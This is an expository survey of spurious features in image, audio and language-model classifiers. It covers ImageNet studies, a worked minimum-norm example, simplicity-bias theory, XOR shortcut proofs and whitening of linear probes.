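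A spurious shared feature occurs in two classes but more often in one of them, and it biases networks towards that class when they classify images of the other. For example, water jets appear in photographs of both fountains and fireboats, which spray water to fight fires. Jets are more common in the fireboat images, so networks misclassify many fountains that have jets as fireboats. These errors lower test accuracy because fountains with jets are ordinary test images.

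The same spurious feature can appear with more than one class. Flowers appear with bees as well as hummingbirds, and hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers. Neuhaus and colleagues found that four networks labelled some photographs of bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

A feature can become harmful without appearing in most of a class's images. For example, the feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%.

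### How common they are in ImageNet

To search all 1,000 classes, Neuhaus and colleagues used a network trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input. The network's score for a class is the sum of its last-layer features, each multiplied by a learned coefficient. For each class, they looked for the directions in which these products varied most across that class's training images. These directions often correspond to subgroups of images, such as hummingbirds at feeders.

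For each of the 128 directions with the largest variance, they altered a plain grey image to increase that direction's contribution to the class score. They kept the ten directions whose images the network assigned to the class most confidently. A researcher marked a direction as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the most strongly matching training images showed the same thing, and heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. Labelling took about 45 seconds per class. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained. Because the search covered only directions of large variance, it provides little evidence about reliance on unfavoured features.

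Neuhaus and colleagues then built Spurious ImageNet, a test set of real photographs that show a spurious feature without the class object, with 75 photographs for each of 100 classes. They included a photograph only if at least two of four networks had predicted the wrong class for it, so the set does not measure how often such errors happen in practice. As a separate check, they gathered ten photographs for each of three classes without using any network's predictions. The network used for the search labelled six of the feeder pictures "hummingbird", eight of the pictures of buildings by canals "gondola" and seven of the US flags "flagpole".

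A network's score for a class is the chance that it assigns that class a higher probability on a random test image of the class than on a random photograph showing only the class's spurious feature. A network that ignored the feature should score close to 1. The table gives average scores over the 100 classes for networks trained on ImageNet, on a larger version with about 21,000 classes, or on the larger version first and then on ImageNet.

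| Network | ImageNet only | Larger version, then ImageNet | Larger version only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |

The improvement may come from the larger version's separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, which require a network to learn that a feeder is not a hummingbird. More classes can therefore help if they include the spurious features. But the larger version also has more images, and a network first trained on two billion captioned images scored 0.912, so the extra classes may not be the main cause. Two networks with a different design, Swin, scored lower when trained on the larger version alone than after further training on ImageNet.

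A high average can hide serious failures. One ConvNeXt-L network scored 0.93 for the class "quill" but labelled more than 70% of the pictures of handwriting without a quill as "quill". It also labelled all 75 photographs without a puck as "puck". The puck in ImageNet's pictures is often missing or too small to see, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network learned the ice hockey players and the rink instead.

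Classifiers trained on features from newer image models can rely on similar spurious features. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on features from DINOv3, an image model released in 2025. To find what a classifier relied on, they edited one visual feature at a time and checked whether the prediction changed. A classifier that separated freight cars from passenger cars relied on graffiti, which Neuhaus and colleagues had also found, and on a view down the rail tracks, which was a new finding. It classified some images of empty tracks as freight cars. Its accuracy was still 96.4% when averaged over the four combinations of class and tracks, so this reliance caused few errors on ordinary photographs.

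In a second task, Bender and colleagues deliberately made water jets more common in training images of fireboats than in those of lifeboats. The jet ranked first among the features that changed the prediction. Accuracy was 98.8% for images with a jet and 93.4% for images without one. Both tasks had only two classes, so they do not show how a jet would affect a third class such as fountains.

### Core for one class, spurious for another

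With many classes, the same feature can be core for some and spurious for others. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) selected the five last-layer features that contributed most to each of 232 classes and asked crowdworkers whether each feature showed the object itself, another object or the background. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, and these affected 93 classes. Some features were spurious for two classes. For example, tree branches were spurious for both the titi (a monkey) and the junco (a bird), and food was spurious for both "plate" and "ice cream".

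Singla and Feizi measured how much a network relied on a feature by adding noise to the part of the image that showed it. A standard network identified drakes with 95.4% accuracy. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5%, while noise on core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6%. In 34 of the 93 classes, at least one spurious region mattered considerably more than at least one core region.

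Singla, Moayeri and Feizi extended the survey to all 1,000 classes in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022). Crowdworkers judged 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs spurious, and these pairs covered 357 classes. One feature, probably a mountain, was spurious for the Alpine ibex, the marmot and skis but core for mountains, valleys and volcanoes. Reducing its weight for every class would make the ibex classifier depend less on scenery but could make volcanoes harder to recognise.

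They also studied the network's errors in the 324 classes that had both core and spurious features. For each class, they compared the images that the network wrongly assigned to the class with those it assigned correctly. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images had higher values for the class's spurious features and lower values for its core features, which suggests that the spurious features caused the errors. In one case, what looks like a cloudy sky led the network to label a fireboat an airship. In 17 classes, the pattern was reversed and the spurious features helped. A flame, for example, can help the network identify a matchstick that is mostly outside the picture. In the other 223 classes, this comparison does not separate the two effects.

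The two ImageNet surveys used different standards, so their totals are not directly comparable. Singla and colleagues counted any predictive feature outside the object, whereas Neuhaus and colleagues required the feature to trigger the class by itself. Their methods also found different features. Singla and colleagues had reported no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet. Neuhaus and colleagues also note that a network with 2,048 last-layer features for 1,000 classes has to reuse some of them for quite different images. Some features that appear shared between classes may therefore combine several unrelated patterns.

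### A five-class test with sounds

Controlled experiments with more than two classes are less common. Four of the five benchmarks in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) have two classes, and the fifth combines five classes with five colours.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, ran such an experiment with recordings of applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. For each target class, they trained a classifier on data in which every target recording contained a particular context sound, such as laughter during applause, and no recording of the other four classes did. They tested the classifier on target recordings with and without the context sound, using the same recordings of the other classes both times. The table gives the average of two recalls (shares of recordings correctly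 identified), one for the target and one for all other classes combined.

| Target | Context in training | Recall with context | Recall without context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Bird | Wind | 0.889 | 0.713 |
| Car | Male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 |
| Dog | Clock | 0.791 | 0.797 |

The first four drops are statistically significant. The other classes' recordings did not change, so each drop comes entirely from the target class, whose recall must have fallen by twice as much. For liquids, recall fell by about 54 percentage points. A classifier trained on recordings without speech scored 0.829 on the same test, so liquids are not especially hard to recognise without it.

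The dog classifier did not depend on the clock, even though the clock was as reliable in training as the other contexts. Perfect correlation was therefore not enough to create reliance, although the experiment does not show why. The experiment tested what happens when a context sound is missing, but not when it appears in another class, so it does not directly measure class extension.

### A worked example with two classes and one shared feature

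A small example shows how the minimum-norm interpolator produces the fireboat error. It is an illustration, not a published result. It has two classes, A and B, with 100 training images each, and three kinds of feature:

- The core feature is +1 in every image of A and −1 in every image of B, and has λ = 1.
- The shared feature s is 1 in 90 images of A and 10 images of B, and 0 in the rest. It has λ = 100.
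- Each image also has a private noise feature with λ = 1,000, which is 1 in that image and 0 in all others.

There can be any number of other classes, but their images contain neither the core feature nor s.

The classifier chooses between A and B by the gap between their scores, which has a target of 1 for images of A, −1 for images of B and 0 for all others. Let c be the core feature's contribution to the gap and h be that of s. Each image's private feature has to supply the difference between the target and whatever these two features contribute for that image.

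| Images | Number | Target | Score from core feature and s | Supplied by private feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with s | 90 | 1 | c + h | 1 − c − h |
| A without s | 10 | 1 | c | 1 − c |
| B with s | 10 | −1 | −c + h | −(1 − c + h) |
| B without s | 90 | −1 | −c | −(1 − c) |

Images of other classes need no correction, because their score and target are both 0. Each contribution adds its square divided by λ to the squared norm, so the interpolator minimises

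c² + h²/100 + [90(1 − c − h)² + 10(1 − c)² + 10(1 − c + h)² + 90(1 − c)²]/1,000.

Setting the derivatives with respect to c and h to zero gives two equations:

1.2c + 0.08h = 0.2

0.08c + 0.11h = 0.08

Their solution is c = 0.124 and h = 0.637. A new image of B that contains s has a gap of −0.124 + 0.637 = +0.51, so the classifier labels it A. Its scores are 0.77 for A, 0.25 for B and 0 for every other class. The image's private feature does not affect the gap, because that feature was 0 in every training image. A new image of B without s has a gap of −0.12, so the classifier labels it correctly.

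The interpolator thus fits all ten training images of B that have s but misclassifies every new image of B that has s, even though the core feature always matches the correct class. Memorising the exceptions to s adds less to the squared norm here than relying fully on the core feature would. If A and B are the only classes, the max-margin classifier coincides with the interpolator here, so it makes the same error.

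The next table changes one property of the example at a time.

| Change | c | h | Gap for a new image of B with s | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.124 | 0.637 | +0.51 | A (wrong) |
| λ of s is 1 instead of 100 | 0.163 | 0.061 | −0.10 | B |
| 1,000 images per class, in the same proportions | 0.577 | 0.335 | −0.24 | B |
| 60 images of B contain s instead of 10 | 0.163 | 0.157 | −0.01 | B |

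With 100 images per class, the error occurs when the λ of s is above about 3. Making s more common in B can also change the sign of the gap, but only when s appears in at least about 60 of the 100 images.

More images help because the norm needed for private corrections grows with the number of images, while the norm needed for a given contribution from the core feature stays the same. This benefit is largely absent from Sagawa and colleagues' model, where the core feature also has exceptions.

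The number of classes matters only because it changes the number of images in each. With 2,000 images split evenly, the classifier is correct with two classes (1,000 images each) but fails with 20 (100 each). The error disappears at about 574 images per class, so the classifier would succeed with three classes and fail with four. Adding classes of 100 images each without taking images from A and B would not change the gap.

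The same example can produce a class extension if we add a third class, C, with 100 images, its own core feature with λ = 1, and no training images that contain s. A new image of C that does contain s then scores 0.80 for A and 0.09 for C. With 1,000 images per class, the scores are 0.79 and 0.50, so the prediction is still wrong. Correcting it would take about 3,200 images per class. The classifier always assigns an image that contains only s to A, however many training images there are, because the training data doesn't link s to any other class more strongly than to A.

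### Accidental matches in small classes

In the example, s is more common in A because of how someone collected the images. Small classes can also acquire spurious features by chance. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a feature that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, regardless of the class. If a class has m training images, called its positives, the feature has the same value in all of them with probability

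2^(1−m).

The first image can have either value, and the other m − 1 images have to match it. Every feature meets this condition when there is one image, one in 16 does when there are five, and one in 512 does when there are ten.

Among 10,000 independent features of this kind, about 20 would still have the same value in all ten images of a class by chance. With 20 images per class, the expected number falls to 0.02. Dividing a fixed dataset into more classes leaves fewer images in each, so accidental matches become much more likely.

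Images from the other classes, called negatives, can expose such a match. To separate two classes of ten images perfectly, a feature must also have the opposite value in all ten images of the second class. The expected number of features that do so, out of 10,000, is only 0.02. Negatives are less useful against features that rarely occur outside the class. Hackstein and Bender give the example of copyright tags, which may be missing from almost every negative.

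The minimum-norm rule can rely partly on a feature that matches imperfectly, so the formula gives only a rough idea of the danger. In the bi-level model, requiring more examples per class than favoured features limits the combined effect of imperfect matches.

Hackstein and Bender's experiments used two classes of unequal size. In one, they trained networks to recognise smiles in celebrity portraits. Ordinary training reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 74.9% with 100 positives and 3,000 negatives, and 84.5% with 200 positives and 2,000 negatives. The 100 extra positives evidently mattered more than the 1,000 extra negatives. But the extra positives also showed the network more kinds of smile, so fewer accidental matches may explain only part of the gain.

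In another experiment, they correlated hospital with class in images of tissue samples. Images from one hospital made up 90% of the 100 positives but only 10% of the negatives. Accuracy averaged over the four combinations of hospital and class was lowest with equal numbers of positives and negatives. It rose with a moderate surplus of negatives, then fell when there were 30 times as many negatives as positives. Extra negatives thus reduced the reliance on the hospital only when the surplus was moderate.

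### The missing theorem

No theorem found so far covers both many classes and a systematic spurious correlation. The bi-level results cover many classes but no such correlation. *Multiclass Classification with Rare Useful Features* (2026) also studies many classes, but in its model a small random subset of features helps to tell the classes apart, the rest are noise, and no feature stops being useful after training.

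Theories that do include spurious features have mostly considered two classes:

- *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves that, early in training, a network's output for majority examples can depend mostly on the spurious feature. This requires small minority groups and a spurious feature that is much less noisy than the core one.
- *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) allows several spurious features at once, each agreeing with the label in a different share of the examples, but the labels are still +1 and −1.

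Two other theories have no classes. Bombari and Mondelli's formulas apply to regression. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat the label as a real number in their theorem about which features to use.

The closest match to a shared feature is an informal argument in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022), which gives only the intuition for a proof. The paper treats a spurious feature as noise shared by several examples and more common in one of two classes. It estimates that the training time before a network uses the feature is inversely proportional to the difference between the two frequencies. In the worked example, the corresponding difference, 90% minus 10%, determines how strongly s aligns with the labels. If s were equally common in A and B, it would contribute nothing to the gap.

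Repeating the calculation for each pair of classes would not be enough to extend the worked example to a theorem. The correct class has to score higher than every other class, and each of these may share a different feature with it. Some of those features may also be core for other classes, as mountains are for volcanoes, so a single image could contain evidence for several wrong classes.

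## Whether neural networks behave the same way

The linear results assume that the features and their scales are fixed. A neural network computes features in its hidden layers and learns them together with the final scores. Each unit in a hidden layer, called a neuron, multiplies its inputs by learned coefficients, adds the results, and applies a simple non-linear function, most commonly ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative sums with zero. Such a network can use patterns that a linear classifier on the same inputs cannot, and it can change the scale of a feature during training.

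### A simple feature against many complex ones

Early experiments suggested that networks favor some features over others much more sharply than the minimum-norm rule does. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets that combine a simple feature with complex ones, where each feature alone predicts the label perfectly. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes perfectly using that feature. A linear feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one piece is enough. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes occupy five alternating intervals, so separating them takes four pieces.

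One dataset had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers scrambled a feature by giving each test example the value from another example chosen at random. Scrambling the linear feature reduced the networks' performance to chance. Scrambling all 49 five-slab features had no effect on the predictions and hardly changed the scores. The result was the same with 249 five-slab features. When the researchers removed the linear feature, the networks learned the five-slab features and classified every example correctly.

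Each image in another dataset had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a 0 above a car in one class and a 1 above a truck in the other. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% using only the photographs.

In a further test, the networks relied on the simple feature even though it could predict only 95% of the labels and every complex feature could predict all of them. They were right on about 95% of test examples. Their training accuracy was higher, between 98% and 100%, which suggests that they memorised most of the training examples that the simple feature got wrong.

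Under the minimum-norm rule, 49 features that agree in training act as a group and can outweigh a single feature. This did not happen here, partly because a slab feature has little or no linear relation to the label. In a 3-slab feature, for example, one class has the value 0 and the other has −1 or 1, so if −1 and 1 are equally common, the feature averages 0 in both classes. Shah and colleagues proved that in a network with one hidden layer, the coefficients on a linear feature grow to about √d times those on a 3-slab feature, where d is the number of inputs. The theorem covers only a small, fixed number of training steps, so it does not show what longer training would do.

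When both features are linear, an extra layer can also make a model rely on one feature instead of both. Suppose a network gives each feature a coefficient a in the first layer and b in the second, so the feature contributes c = ab√λ. The smallest a² + b² for a given contribution is 2|c|/√λ, twice the size of the coefficient a linear model would need, so minimising the sum of squares in the network is equivalent to minimising the ℓ1 norm of the linear model. In the earlier example with λ values of 9 and 1, a network with the smallest sum of squared coefficients would therefore use only the favoured feature, whereas the minimum-norm linear fit splits its reliance 9 to 1. This is only a rough guide to real networks, whose neurons mix many features.

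*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), a later study of the stacked pictures, found that the top-ranked components in a spectral analysis of trained networks respond to the photograph. This complicates the conclusion that networks learn nothing about the photographs. Scrambling tests which features the predictions depend on, but a network may have learned others as well.

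### When the simple feature leaves something undecided

In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) also joined digits to photographs but used four classes. In training, the digit 1 appeared with automobiles and cats, and another digit appeared with trucks and dogs. The label was always the object in the photograph, so the digit only narrowed the choice to two classes. The test images combined digits and photographs freely.

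The network used both features. It labelled 99.73% of the test images with the digit 1 as either automobile or cat, and chose between the two based on the photograph. It labelled 99% of dogs shown with the digit 1 as cats. Its overall accuracy was 49%, because half of the test images had a digit associated with the wrong pair of classes. But it distinguished vehicles from animals 96.8% of the time, almost as often as a network trained on the photographs alone (98.3%). When Du took the labels from the digits instead, the network did not use the photographs, as in the 2020 experiments.

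The two studies differ in how many training examples the simple feature leaves misclassified. In the two-class dataset, the digit alone lets a network classify every training example correctly, so learning the photographs could hardly reduce the loss. In Du's dataset, a network that used only the digit would get half of the training examples wrong. The noisy feature in Shah and colleagues' further test also left some examples misclassified, but few enough that the networks could apparently memorise most of them.

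The linear account predicts the same pattern, because in it a feature contributes to the gap between two classes only if it helps to separate them in training. Automobiles and cats had the same digit, so only the photograph could separate them, whereas the digit separated cats from dogs perfectly. The network could therefore fit the training data without learning much about how cats and dogs look different. This may be why retraining only the last layer on freely combined images raised accuracy to just 68%, compared with 88% for the network trained on photographs alone.

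### Availability and predictivity

The number of pieces in a decision boundary is only one thing that affects how easy a feature is to use. Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). A large feature weight or a simple encoding makes a feature more available. The researchers made some features less available by passing them through layers of a random network, which the model then had to undo.

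Using a shortcut can be statistically justified, so "shortcut bias" is defined as a model's reliance on the shortcut minus that of an optimal classifier for the same data. In experiments, this bias increased with network depth. When two features were equally predictive but one was 32 times larger, networks with ReLU or another non-linear activation function had a stronger bias than a network of the same size with only linear layers.

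To explain this, Hermann and colleagues approximated a very wide two-layer network with a kernel method, which makes predictions using a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. They then asked how the prediction changes when one feature increases slightly.

- With linear layers, the prediction consists of a single linear pattern. Enlarging a feature multiplies the whole pattern by a constant, so its shape does not change.
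- With ReLU, the prediction mixes the linear pattern with a curved one. Enlarging a feature changes the proportions of the mixture, and so changes the shape.

For ReLU, the prediction is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of a²μ², where a is the feature's scale and μ measures its predictivity. If two features are equally predictive, the network is always biased towards the larger one, and a less predictive feature can make up for this with enough extra scale. The theorem gives the direction of this bias but little idea of its size. The difference first appears in the ninth derivative, so small changes in scale have a tiny effect. The proof also replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes little variation within each class.

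The linear network that Hermann and colleagues call "unbiased" can still rely on some features more than others, because its single pattern multiplies each feature by the square of its scale, as in the contribution formula. Non-linearity adds a second effect.

The same bias appeared with images. A standard network trained on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square relied too much on the larger shape, even when the smaller one predicted the label better. On Waterbirds images, Hermann and colleagues kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where bird and background disagreed fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. Making the background smaller or removing its colour reduced the bias, which suggests its size and colour had made it more available.

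### A proof for a network that learns its own features

Kernel approximations keep the features fixed during training, so they leave out the main difference between networks and linear models. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a network that learns its features.

Each of the d inputs in their model is +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive-or (XOR). Neither input alone predicts the label, so a linear classifier cannot use them. The third input is the shortcut, which equals the label in the majority group and its opposite in the minority group. The remaining inputs are random noise. All inputs have the same scale, so the shortcut does not have the kind of advantage that applies to linear models.

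| Part of the theorem | Value |
|---|---|
| Network | Two layers with ReLU, both trained |
| Training | Stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss, with new examples in every batch |
| Examples per batch | Well above d·log⁶(d)/θ², where θ is the starting size of the coefficients |
| Number of steps | About log(d)/η, where η is the step size |
| Minority share | Well below 1/log(d) |
| Test accuracy on the majority | At least 1 − d^(−C) for a large constant C |
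| Test accuracy on the minority | At most d^(−C) |

As d grows, the network therefore classifies almost every majority example correctly and almost every minority example incorrectly. If θ shrinks only as a power of log(d), the total number of examples is about d times a power of log(d). Earlier work showed that about this many examples are enough for the same kind of network to learn XOR when there is no shortcut. If θ is much smaller, the theorem requires far more examples, and the network still fails to learn XOR.

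The network comes to rely on the shortcut because the part that uses it grows sooner. As in Nagarajan and colleagues' statistical skew, the first training steps follow each input's average correlation with the label, so the shortcut pushes each neuron in a consistent direction. The XOR inputs affect a neuron's growth only through examples near the point where its ReLU switches on. Both parts of the network grow exponentially, but the shortcut part has an early lead of a factor of about √d. After about log(log(d))/η steps, the network already predicts almost entirely from the shortcut.

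During the rest of training, the shortcut limits the growth of the XOR signal. Most majority examples now have large margins, so they contribute little to learning XOR. Minority examples still have a strong influence, but there are too few of them to change the outcome. Unlike the failure in Sagawa and colleagues' model, this one does not depend on memorising, because the network is never trained on the same batch twice.

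The theorem requires the minority share to shrink as d grows. If the share stays fixed, the minority examples eventually stop the shortcut from growing, and the network may learn XOR later. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough minority, several neurons began to learn XOR after about 500 steps. Other neurons kept the shortcut, and the network never lost it completely.

For an idealised single neuron with a fixed minority share m, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculated how long the XOR part takes to overtake the shortcut:

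time = log(√γ/w₀) / (2m(1 − m)γ), where γ = log((1 − m)/m).

Here w₀ is the initial size of the XOR part, and time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, counted from when the shortcut levels off. With w₀ = 0.001, the time is about 18 for a 10% minority, 84 for 1% and 571 for 0.1%. A network could therefore fail on a small minority that it would have learned to classify with more training.

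The proof covers only two-class problems with one shortcut and one core signal. It also relies on inputs being exactly +1 or −1. LaBonte and Muthukumar expect that it would be difficult to extend to deeper networks.

### Learning as compression

In the XOR model, more data does not help if the minority share is too small. Marty and colleagues predict that in other settings the amount of data decides which feature a network uses. They compare learning to sending the labels to someone who already has the inputs, in as few bits as possible. One can send a rule followed by corrections for what the rule gets wrong. The total length for N examples is

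L + N × ℓ,

where L is the length of the rule and ℓ is the average number of bits needed per label once the rule is known. A short but inaccurate rule gives the smallest total when N is small. A longer and more accurate rule takes over when N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in ℓ.

For example, a colour that matches the label 75% of the time leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. If a rule based on shape is perfect but takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it becomes the better choice after about 1,230 examples. If the colour matches 90% of the time, the shape rule becomes the better choice after about 2,130 examples.

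Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. They coloured the digits and, in one scenario, added a watermark of black and white pixels along the right edge. Each picture belonged to one of two environments, and the colour that indicated 0–4 in one indicated 5–9 in the other. A network could use the watermark to identify the environment only if it had memorised 100 random patterns.

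| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Digit shape matches the label | 100% | 85% |
| Colour alone matches the label | 75% | 50% |
| Colour and watermark together | No useful watermark | Determine the label exactly |
| Predicted change as data increase | From colour to shape | From shape to watermark and colour |

More data should thus help in Scenario A, where the network shifts from a simple shortcut to the core feature. In Scenario B, more data should eventually hurt, because the network shifts from the core feature to a complex cue that would fail in a new environment.

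The researchers trained small networks on datasets of different sizes and measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled each feature. Both predicted changes occurred. Across many versions of the task, the dataset sizes at which they occurred had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes. The first change happened with less data when colour was less reliable, and the second needed more data when the set of watermarks was larger. The networks changed gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

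This is strong evidence that the trade-off predicts behaviour in these tasks, but the measure of simplicity was not independent of the networks. To estimate the length of a rule, Marty and colleagues trained the same kind of network on data where only one feature was informative, and added up its excess loss during training. A rule therefore counts as simple if these networks learn it from few examples. Even making a pixel brighter could shorten the estimated length of a rule that uses it, if networks then learn the rule faster. The experiment mainly shows that the speed at which a network learns each of two features separately predicts which one it will use when both are present.

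Scenario A resembles Bombari and Mondelli's model, where more data reduced reliance on the spurious feature. Scenario B is closer to Sagawa and colleagues' model, because its core feature is noisy.

### One number for each feature

Experiments with language models have found that a single number per feature can often predict which of two correlated features a classifier learns. The experiments used 37 text features with two values each, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and true or false. In a typical case, a classifier was trained to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested on Spanish prose and English code to see which feature it had learned. The experiments compared two kinds of classifier based on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. One was a probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the model's fixed internal activations. The other was a fine-tuned version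 of the model, in which training changes the model's own weights.

The experimenters estimated a strength for each feature, so that the difference between two strengths predicted how strongly the classifier would follow one feature over the other, much as Elo ratings predict the results of chess games. For pairs left out of the estimation, the strengths correctly predicted which feature the classifier would follow in 96.5% of cases for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuning. Language was among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy were among the weakest, so a classifier meant to detect either of those two could easily learn a correlated feature instead.

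For probes, a feature's strength depended mostly on how much it changed the activations. A short calculation shows why. Suppose one feature shifts the activations by a vector u and the other by v. In training they always agree, so the averages of the two classes differ along u + v, and a simple probe measures how far an example lies in that direction. An example where the features disagree is shifted along u − v instead, which gives it a score proportional to

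(u + v)·(u − v) = |u|² − |v|².

The feature with the larger shift has more influence, and how much more depends on the squares of the shifts, much as a feature's contribution in a linear model depends on λ.

Fine-tuning followed this rule less closely. Some features, such as a random string inserted once into the text, were much stronger in fine-tuning than expected from their effect on the activations. Intensifying the losing feature, for instance by turning every sentence into a lie, shifted fine-tuned classifiers over fifteen times as much as it shifted probes. The two rankings of features had a correlation of 0.63.

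With six correlated features and several classes, the two methods only partly agreed, so the strengths from two-class contests may not carry over to multiclass problems. The results are also less certain than the precise figures suggest. AI agents did most of the experimental work, nobody reviewed their code in detail, and the lead experimenter estimated about an 80% chance that the overall story is correct.

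### Where "favoured" has a clear meaning

A feature's λ is well defined when a linear classifier uses a fixed representation, as in probes on a language model and classifiers trained on the outputs of a frozen image network. One can measure how much the representation varies along each direction before training the classifier, and the linear theory applies directly. Kernel approximations of wide networks are similar because their features also stay fixed during training.

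The last layer of a fully trained network is a less clear case. It is a linear classifier whose input scale can be measured, but the earlier layers learned those inputs from the same labels. In the XOR model, the shortcut and the core signal start with the same scale, and training makes the shortcut dominant in the hidden layer. The shortcut's large scale there results from the network's bias toward it, so it cannot fully explain that bias. A weak signal in the hidden layer may still be useful, which is why Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, retrain the last layer to measure how much a network has learned about the core features.

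The features a network favours can change from one stage of training to the next while its hidden layers are still learning. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) analyses the early stage for networks whose coefficients start very small. It proves that each neuron's growth during this stage depends on the average, over the training data, of its output times the label. The neurons that dominate the network gather around the few directions where this average is largest in absolute value, and adding more neurons does not change these directions. Both the scale of a feature and its alignment with the label affect the average, as they do in the contribution formula.

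This description holds only while the network's scores are close to zero. Tsoy and Konstantinov showed that the bias becomes stronger late in training on XOR-like data, under an assumption they checked in experiments. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with a larger minority, however, the core signal emerged late. Dragutinović and colleagues found with Muon that the optimiser also matters.

Tsoy and Konstantinov inferred that a network might contain more useful features midway through training than at the end. Their experiments with joined digits and photographs supported this, because networks trained to a very low loss were harder to adapt to a new task.

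## Changing which features are favoured

If classifiers rely on features because of their scale, changing the scale should change which features they rely on, even when the examples and labels stay the same. Researchers have tried this by rescaling the data, varying the penalty on large coefficients and switching training methods. Most of these changes use no information about which features are spurious, so they can also weaken a favoured feature that carries the true pattern.

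### How whitening works

Whitening replaces the features with new ones that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It subtracts each feature's average, rotates the data to a set of uncorrelated directions, and divides each direction by its standard deviation. An example x becomes

z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀx,

where U holds the directions and Λ holds the variances along them.

Standardisation is a simpler and more common step that divides each original feature by its own standard deviation but leaves correlations in place. Suppose a core and a spurious feature both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Standardisation changes nothing here, so the variance along the direction where the two features agree (1.8) is still nine times the variance along the direction where they disagree (0.2). A classifier needs the second direction to tell the features apart. Whitening rescales both directions to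 variance 1.

Whitening cannot separate features that always match in training. In the earlier example, two features with λ values of 9 and 1 both equalled the label, so all the training examples lie on one line. Whitening rescales the line as a whole, so the contributions stay at 0.9 and 0.1. Standardisation would change them to 0.5 each.

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* derives what the max-margin classifier learns from whitened data in its version of Sagawa and colleagues' model. Before scaling, the core and spurious features both have noise variance σ². The label and the spurious attribute have correlation ρ, and γ is the spurious feature's weight. As the numbers of examples and noise features grow in a fixed ratio, with more noise features than examples, the coefficients approach these limits:

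core: (1 + σ² − ρ²) / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)

spurious: ρσ² / (γ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²))

With σ² = 0.01, ρ = 0.8 (a 90% majority) and γ = 5, the core coefficient is 0.37/0.3801, or about 0.97, and the spurious coefficient is 0.008/1.9005, or about 0.004. These match the earlier contributions of 0.97 and 0.02, because the spurious contribution is the coefficient times γ. Doubling γ halves the spurious coefficient, so the contribution stays at 0.02. This small remaining reliance on the spurious feature is due to noise in the core feature. If σ² were 0, the limits would be exactly 1 and 0.

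### Whitening on the benchmarks

To test whitening on real data, the same paper took an image network pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned it on Waterbirds or CelebA, and fitted a logistic regression to its last-layer features. For MultiNLI, it used the language model BERT. It chose the strength of the regression's penalty on large coefficients by accuracy averaged over classes, so the procedure needed no group labels.

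On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardisation, so standardisation did about ten points worse than no preprocessing. The paper reports that standardisation also reduced reliance on high-variance directions, though less than whitening did. Reducing that reliance is evidently not enough to improve worst-group accuracy.

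The paper suggests that there was no significant gain on MultiNLI because negation words may not be a "simple" feature in this sense, and because a classifier may need them to recognise whether one sentence follows from another.

Whitening also improved some methods that target spurious correlations. One of them, Deep Feature Reweighting, refits the last layer on a sample with equal numbers from each group. Adding whitening raised its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two datasets. Whitening lowered the worst-group accuracy of another method, NeuronTune, by 0.8 points on MultiNLI.

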